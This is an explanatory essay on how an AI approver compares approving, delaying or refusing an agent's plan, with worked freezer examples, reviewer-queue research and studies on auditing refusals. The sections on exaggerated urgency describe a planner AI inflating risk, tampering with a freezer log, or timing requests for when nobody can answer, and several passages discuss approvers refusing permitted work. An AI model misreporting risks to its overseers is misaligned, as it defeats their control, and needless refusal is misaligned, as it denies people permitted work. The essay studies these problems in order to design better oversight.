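An approver can weigh a refusal or a delay against an approval only if it forecasts the outcomes of all three in the same units. No published standard for AI agents sets out the whole comparison. The following procedure combines decision rules from drug regulation and health economics with recent research on AI oversight.

### Comparing four answers side by side

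1. **Forecast four futures over the same period.** The plan goes ahead now, a smaller version goes ahead, the approver waits until a stated time, or it refuses. Each forecast includes what people would do instead.
2. **Record the irreversible losses in each future.** These include deaths, destroyed goods and missed deadlines, but not losses that people can make up later.
3. **Record who bears each loss.** A false approval often harms the organisation that runs the approver, while a false refusal may harm people outside it who never hear of the decision.
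4. **Record when the chance to act closes.** It may disappear at a fixed time or shrink steadily.
5. **Pick the answer with the lowest expected loss.** If the only choices are yes and no, this is the *H*/(*H* + *B*) rule. Waiting has to prevent more harm than it causes.
6. **Choose a timeout default for this plan,** instead of using one default for every plan.

Waiting for information makes sense only if the information could change the answer. Similarly, *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows that when an agent's plan breaks down partway through, measuring the damage first has no value if every likely result leads to the same choice.

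A full comparison takes time, so it would be wasteful for most of an agent's actions. A standing rule is enough when a later "yes" would deliver the same benefit to the same people.

### A failing freezer

Suppose a clinic's freezer holds 10,000 doses of vaccine and is failing. Each hour there is a 20% chance that it warms up and spoils them all. An AI system that monitors the equipment proposes moving the stock to another building, which has a 3% chance of ruining it. If a pharmacist spends an hour checking the plan, that chance falls to 0.5%. Refusing the plan would leave the doses where they are until staff arrive in eight hours. The expected losses, in doses, are:

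- **Approve now:** 10,000 × 3% = 300.
- **Check for an hour, then move:** 10,000 × (20% + 80% × 0.5%) = 2,040.
- **Refuse until morning:** 10,000 × (1 − 0.8⁸) ≈ 8,300.

The check makes the move safer by about 250 doses, but the freezer is expected to spoil 2,000 in the meantime. If *h* is the hourly risk of spoilage, checking first is better than approving now only if

*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.5% < 3%,

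which means *h* must be below about 2.5%.

A smaller version of the plan would move half the doses now and check the arrangements for the rest. The table compares all four answers at hourly risks of 20% and 1%. It leaves out the small risk of moving any surviving doses in the morning.

| Answer | Expected loss at 20% an hour | Chance of losing every dose at 20% an hour | Expected loss at 1% an hour |
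|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve now** | 300 | 3% | 300 |
| **Move half now, check the rest** | 1,170 | 0.6% | 225 |
| **Check for an hour, then move** | 2,040 | 20.4% | 150 |
| **Refuse until morning** | 8,300 | 83% | 770 |

Moving half the doses now and half later never has the lowest expected loss, because its expected loss is the average of moving them all now and moving them all later. But if the two halves face independent risks, splitting them has by far the lowest chance of leaving the clinic with nothing. That may matter more than expected loss if the clinic needs at least some vaccine to contain an outbreak.

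Who bears the loss also depends on whether a supplier can replace the doses by morning. If it can, the clinic loses money; otherwise, patients go without protection, and some may catch the disease before new stock arrives.

### Choosing the timeout default

The pharmacist may not answer. If silence means waiting or refusing, the doses stay in the freezer and the expected loss climbs towards 8,300.

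At a 20% hourly risk, leaving the doses in the freezer loses about 37 of them, on average, in the first minute. An answer that removed all the danger from the move would save 300 doses, so it is worth waiting at most about eight minutes for one. At a 1% hourly risk, the limit is about three hours. Both limits are generous, since real checks remove only part of the danger and the pharmacist may be asleep. Once the limit has passed, the best default for this plan is to go ahead.

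If nobody answers a request to delete old backups, the default should be "no", because the files will still be there tomorrow and nobody can restore them once they are deleted. For a plan to go ahead by default, the stock's owner must also have consented in advance, or the AI is granting itself permission. Going ahead by default also gives an AI seeking approval a reason to send requests at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer, so the clinic should limit which plans qualify.

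### When several plans need the same person

One person often reviews requests from many agents, and every request delays the others. Research from 2025 and 2026 has begun to assign a penalty to that delay. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) lets the penalty for consulting an expert include the time the expert takes, so a quick reviewer may be a better choice than a slightly more accurate one.

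*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that can answer a question itself or pass it to experts, who are always right but may have a backlog. Each question in the queue adds a holding cost every period. Suppose that cost is 1, a wrong answer costs 100, and the experts can clear one question every two periods on average. If we ignore later questions and any fee for the review, passing a question to idle experts costs 2, so the AI should do it when its own answer has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If nine questions are already waiting, passing on another costs 20, so the AI should do it only when its chance of error is above 20%.

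An approver that followed this rule would decide more plans alone when its human reviewers were busy. That is reasonable for plans that are easy to reverse. But the rule is dangerous if it uses the average harm from a wrong answer across all plans, because the approver could then approve a plan that does permanent damage just because its reviewers were busy.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives each task a delay cost, which is higher for urgent tasks. The agents all put their questions to the same person, who is only sometimes available. While waiting, an agent can search old records for the answer or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it.

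They find that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, since it can work while it waits. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work, because asking at once becomes its best option. An agent that will need permission at midnight should therefore ask in the afternoon, and a low number of requests is a poor measure of how good an agent is.

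Answering the most urgent question first does not always work either. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should help A. But if a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, they should help B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably free them for the third task. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always give the right order. Their method evaluates tasks in pairs, and in 864 simulated cases it reduced costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

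Both models penalize delay at a constant rate, so they would need an added sudden loss to represent an opportunity that closes at midnight. They also assume that the system has the true figure for the loss from delay, although in practice the agent asking for approval may supply that figure.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian limit waiting in a simpler way. If an agent cannot confirm something, it makes one specific check and then either continues or hands the task to a person. In preliminary tests across 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing their rules blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and achieved 75–92% usability in scenarios where the action was authorised. The usability figures don't show which authorised actions were held up, so we can't tell from them how much the lost usability matters.

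### Exaggerated urgency

A planner rewarded for getting plans approved can make this comparison misleading by exaggerating urgency, whether or not it intends to deceive. If the freezer's true hourly risk is 1%, the expected loss is about 150 doses from checking for an hour and 300 from approving now. If the planner claims the risk is 20%, approving now wrongly looks much better than checking.

Transplant medicine has long experience with this problem, because a patient who seems more urgent gets an organ sooner. In the United States, a hospital can request a higher priority for a heart patient than the standard criteria allow. The patient gets that priority at once, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards, so the default is approval.

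In *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) studied 8,269 patients whose hospitals had requested status exceptions. A quarter of them received a heart before the board had received the application. Boards later denied the requests of 115 of these patients, who had gone ahead of 7,381 others.

Counting everyone passed over would overstate the harm, because each heart could have gone to only one of them. About 1.6% of those passed over died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. If the 115 hearts had gone to typical patients among those passed over, they might have prevented about two such outcomes in that time. The true figure could be higher, since the hearts would have gone to people near the top of the list.

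Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before they take effect. They cite the liver transplant system, which centralised its prior review in 2019. Approval rates fell and decisions came sooner, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. This is encouraging evidence that an approver can check urgency without causing harm through refusal or delay, at least when the check is quick.

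Not every request was exaggerated, however. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions at the two highest priority levels died less often while waiting than other patients at those levels, but at the next two levels, patients with exceptions died more often. An approver that discounted every claim of urgency equally would have treated that second group unfairly.

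### Independent estimates and past claims

The simplest protection is to get the estimate from a separate forecaster that gains nothing from approval. It could work out the risk from the freezer's temperature log. This fails if the planner can influence the evidence. For example, an AI that controls the freezer's thermostat could make the log look alarming.

Hospitals have had similar opportunities. Until March 2002, American liver patients moved up the waiting list if they were in intensive care. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, shows that after this rule ended, intensive care use fell most in areas with several transplant centres, which suggests that competition for organs had influenced where hospitals put their patients. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that the clinical features that set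 priority for hearts, especially the use of heart-support devices, can also be manipulated. A good measure of urgency is therefore one the planner cannot change by acting differently.

An approver can also score a planner's past claims about risk. The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true risk is 1%, a planner that claims 20% averages 0.046, while an honest planner that claims 1% averages 0.010. Twenty claims would often be enough to reveal the difference, because the chance of no failure in 20 separate hours is about 1% if the hourly risk is 20%, but 82% if it is 1%.

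This works for the freezer because the freezer keeps running after the doses are gone, so anyone can see whether it fails. It doesn't work when the plan removes the danger, as a security update does. A planner could also build a good record on small claims and then exaggerate once, when a lot depends on the answer.

Another option is to make people give something up for priority. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a system makes a single decision and gives priority to whoever reports the greatest urgency, everyone will report the maximum. It proposes giving people tokens to bid for priority over many rounds. Those who win priority give up tokens, which the system redistributes to everyone, so people who exaggerate their urgency have fewer tokens left for a real emergency. In simulations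 of one such scheme, *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) found that users bid more when their need was greater. The results came close to the best possible allocation, although the system never saw anyone's true urgency.

Tokens could discourage a planner from marking every request as urgent when several compete for a reviewer's attention. But they work only on a planner that takes its later requests into account, and a planner with two real emergencies in one night might run out of tokens.

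### Limits that no claimed urgency can override

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that an AI agent cannot obtain if it fails a minimum safety requirement, however good its average results. For agents that act without approval at the time, software blocks any action outside fixed bounds. An approver could likewise refuse certain actions, however urgent the planner claims they are.

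Such limits do harm when the emergency is real. Suppose the clinic always checks for an hour before letting the AI move stock. When the hourly risk is 20%, the limit loses 1,740 more doses than approving at once. When the risk is only 1%, the limit saves about 150 doses. If those are the only two possibilities, the limit reduces the average loss only if more than about 92% of the planner's claims of a 20% risk are false.

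The case for a limit is much stronger when a single bad approval could do more harm than waiting. Leaving the freezer alone can lose at most 10,000 doses. If the plan would also give the AI control of a national store of 10 million doses, with a 0.2% chance of ruining them, the expected loss is 20,000 doses. No claim about the freezer could then justify approval, because even its certain failure would lose fewer doses. An approver that knows how much is at stake can set such limits in advance, without judging whether the planner is honest.

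A limit on access to the national store would do real harm if the store were failing. Keeping someone on call who can lift the limit would reduce that harm, and their salary is part of the cost of the limit.

### Why approvers rarely learn from refusals

A refused plan, like a refused drug, leaves no evidence of the good it would have done. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court can see whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them.

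D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. When human officers had approved a loan that an AI would have refused, repayment records showed which was right, but when they had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The observable mistakes mainly cost the lender money, while the unobservable ones mainly harmed applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants.

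The missing results also let errors persist. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the system learns whether the AI's answer was right only when it passes the question to an expert. If it overestimates the AI's reliability early on, it stops consulting the expert and can't correct the error. Saketos and colleagues correct for this by assuming the AI is as unreliable as the evidence allows until there are enough reviews. A plan approver has the opposite problem, because its evidence comes from approvals. If it overestimates the risk of a type of plan, it refuses all such plans and never learns that they were safe.

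A randomised comparison can reveal false refusals without anyone running a refused plan. Suppose a company randomly splits 2,000 plans between two approvers, 1,000 to each.

| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 800 | 900 |
| **Approved and turned out badly** | 40 | 50 |
| **Approved and turned out well** | 760 | 850 |

Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of good plans. B approved 90 more of them, so it must have refused about 90 fewer. It also approved 10 more bad plans. B is the better approver unless a false approval does more than nine times as much harm as a false refusal.

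*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of comparison and applies it to judges who decided cases with or without an AI's risk assessment. The assessments did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

The comparison measures the difference between two approvers but not how many good plans both refuse. It is also less precise for an AI approver that has never made real decisions. If people refused 50 plans that the AI would have approved, the records cannot show how many of those approvals, from none to all 50, would have been right. D'Amour explains that data from two human-run systems can narrow this uncertainty further than data from either alone.

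### Following up refused plans

Hospitals sometimes check what happens to patients they turn away. Sridharan, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *Triage of Critically Ill Patients*, followed 231 patients whom a Swiss hospital had refused intensive care because they seemed too well to need it. Within a week, 2 had died and 14 had entered intensive care, or 6.9% in total. This is only a rough estimate of how many refusals were mistakes, because some of the 16 might have deteriorated anyway and others among the 231 might have recovered faster in intensive care.

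Death rates after refusal can vary greatly with the reason for it. *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals* found that 47% of all patients refused intensive care at a South African hospital died within seven days. Of those doctors judged too sick to benefit, 84% died, compared with about 6% of those judged too well. The 84% may mean that the doctors were right about most of these patients, or that refusal hastened their deaths, so a death rate after refusal doesn't estimate how many deaths refusal caused.

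An AI approver could record its reason for each refusal and check later what happened, such as whether a freezer failed or whether someone carried out the refused action by hand. If users repeatedly do what the approver refused and nothing goes wrong, the approver is probably refusing too much.

An approver can count a "no" or "later" most easily when the thing at stake exists whether or not the plan goes ahead. In *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026), a separate program tracked the prices of cryptocurrency tokens after a trading system had rejected them. Even then, the later prices don't establish how much profit the system would have made, because its own purchase might have moved the market.

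Rejections are also easy to lose track of. In Kamat's data, only 49% of the 2,997 rejections had a matching later observation. Some rejections happened before the tracking program started, and the program stopped following a rejection whenever the system rejected the same token again. An agent that keeps resubmitting a refused plan could cause the same gap.

### Replaying and simulating refused plans

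Software tasks allow a better test, because researchers can run the same task with and without an approver. *AgentGuard* (2026) did this for 300 runs of a coding agent with a guardrail. The guardrail prevented abnormal actions in 129 runs and preserved all the useful work in 100 of those. Fifty-five runs lost some useful work. If both counts use the same definition of useful work, the guardrail prevented abnormal actions in 29 of those 55 runs, and the other 26 lost work without a gain in safety.

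*LEANGUARD* (2026) made a similar comparison on a standard benchmark for tool-using agents. Without the guardrail, agents completed 72.7% of tasks, and replays showed that at least 33 forbidden actions had changed something. With the guardrail, no forbidden action ran, and agents completed 68.9% of tasks when it simply refused and 70.9% when it gave feedback. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance. Much of the loss from a refusal may therefore come from not telling the agent what it did wrong.

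Outside such test environments, an approver needs a simulator, often a "world model" trained to predict how its surroundings respond to actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, point out that the usual tests measure things like the clarity of predicted images or success at a task, but not how well the model predicts the results of actions that nobody took. An audit of refusals needs those predictions to be accurate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) adds that agents with access to a simulator make poor use of it when they plan.

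Simulation may also repeat the approver's mistake. If the simulator was trained only on approved plans, it has the least data on the kinds of plan that the approver refuses.

### Approving some low-stakes plans at random

The most direct way to find out whether refused plans are good is to let a few of them run. Suppose an approver refuses 1,000 low-stakes plans a month, then allows 50 of them, chosen at random. If 10 turn out well, about 20% of the refusals were mistakes. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 11% to 33%, but even the low end would mean more than 100 false refusals a month.

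Random choice gives an unbiased estimate but wastes some approvals on plans that are almost certainly bad. An approver can learn faster by favouring plans it is unsure about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this idea on applications to a large company. One algorithm chose the applicants with the best predicted prospects, while another gave extra credit to those whose prospects were most uncertain. The study estimated that the company would hire 32% of the first algorithm's choices and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of its own recruiters' choices.

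Exploring therefore did five percentage points worse than pure prediction, but still far better than people. It also gave more chances to applicants from groups the company had seldom interviewed. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed would have risen from 9.4% to 24.3%, whereas pure prediction would have cut it to 4.2%. An approver with little experience of a new type of plan could make the same mistake as pure prediction and keep choosing familiar types.

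But an unsuccessful interview wastes an hour, while a bad plan can destroy a database. Exploratory approvals should cover only actions that are easy to reverse, with a cap on the total damage. The planner should not be able to tell which requests are part of the test or improve its odds by submitting the same plan many times.

Results from these plans are also weak evidence about high-stakes ones. An approver may refuse too many file deletions and too few bank transfers, and approving a few more deletions at random would reveal only the first error.
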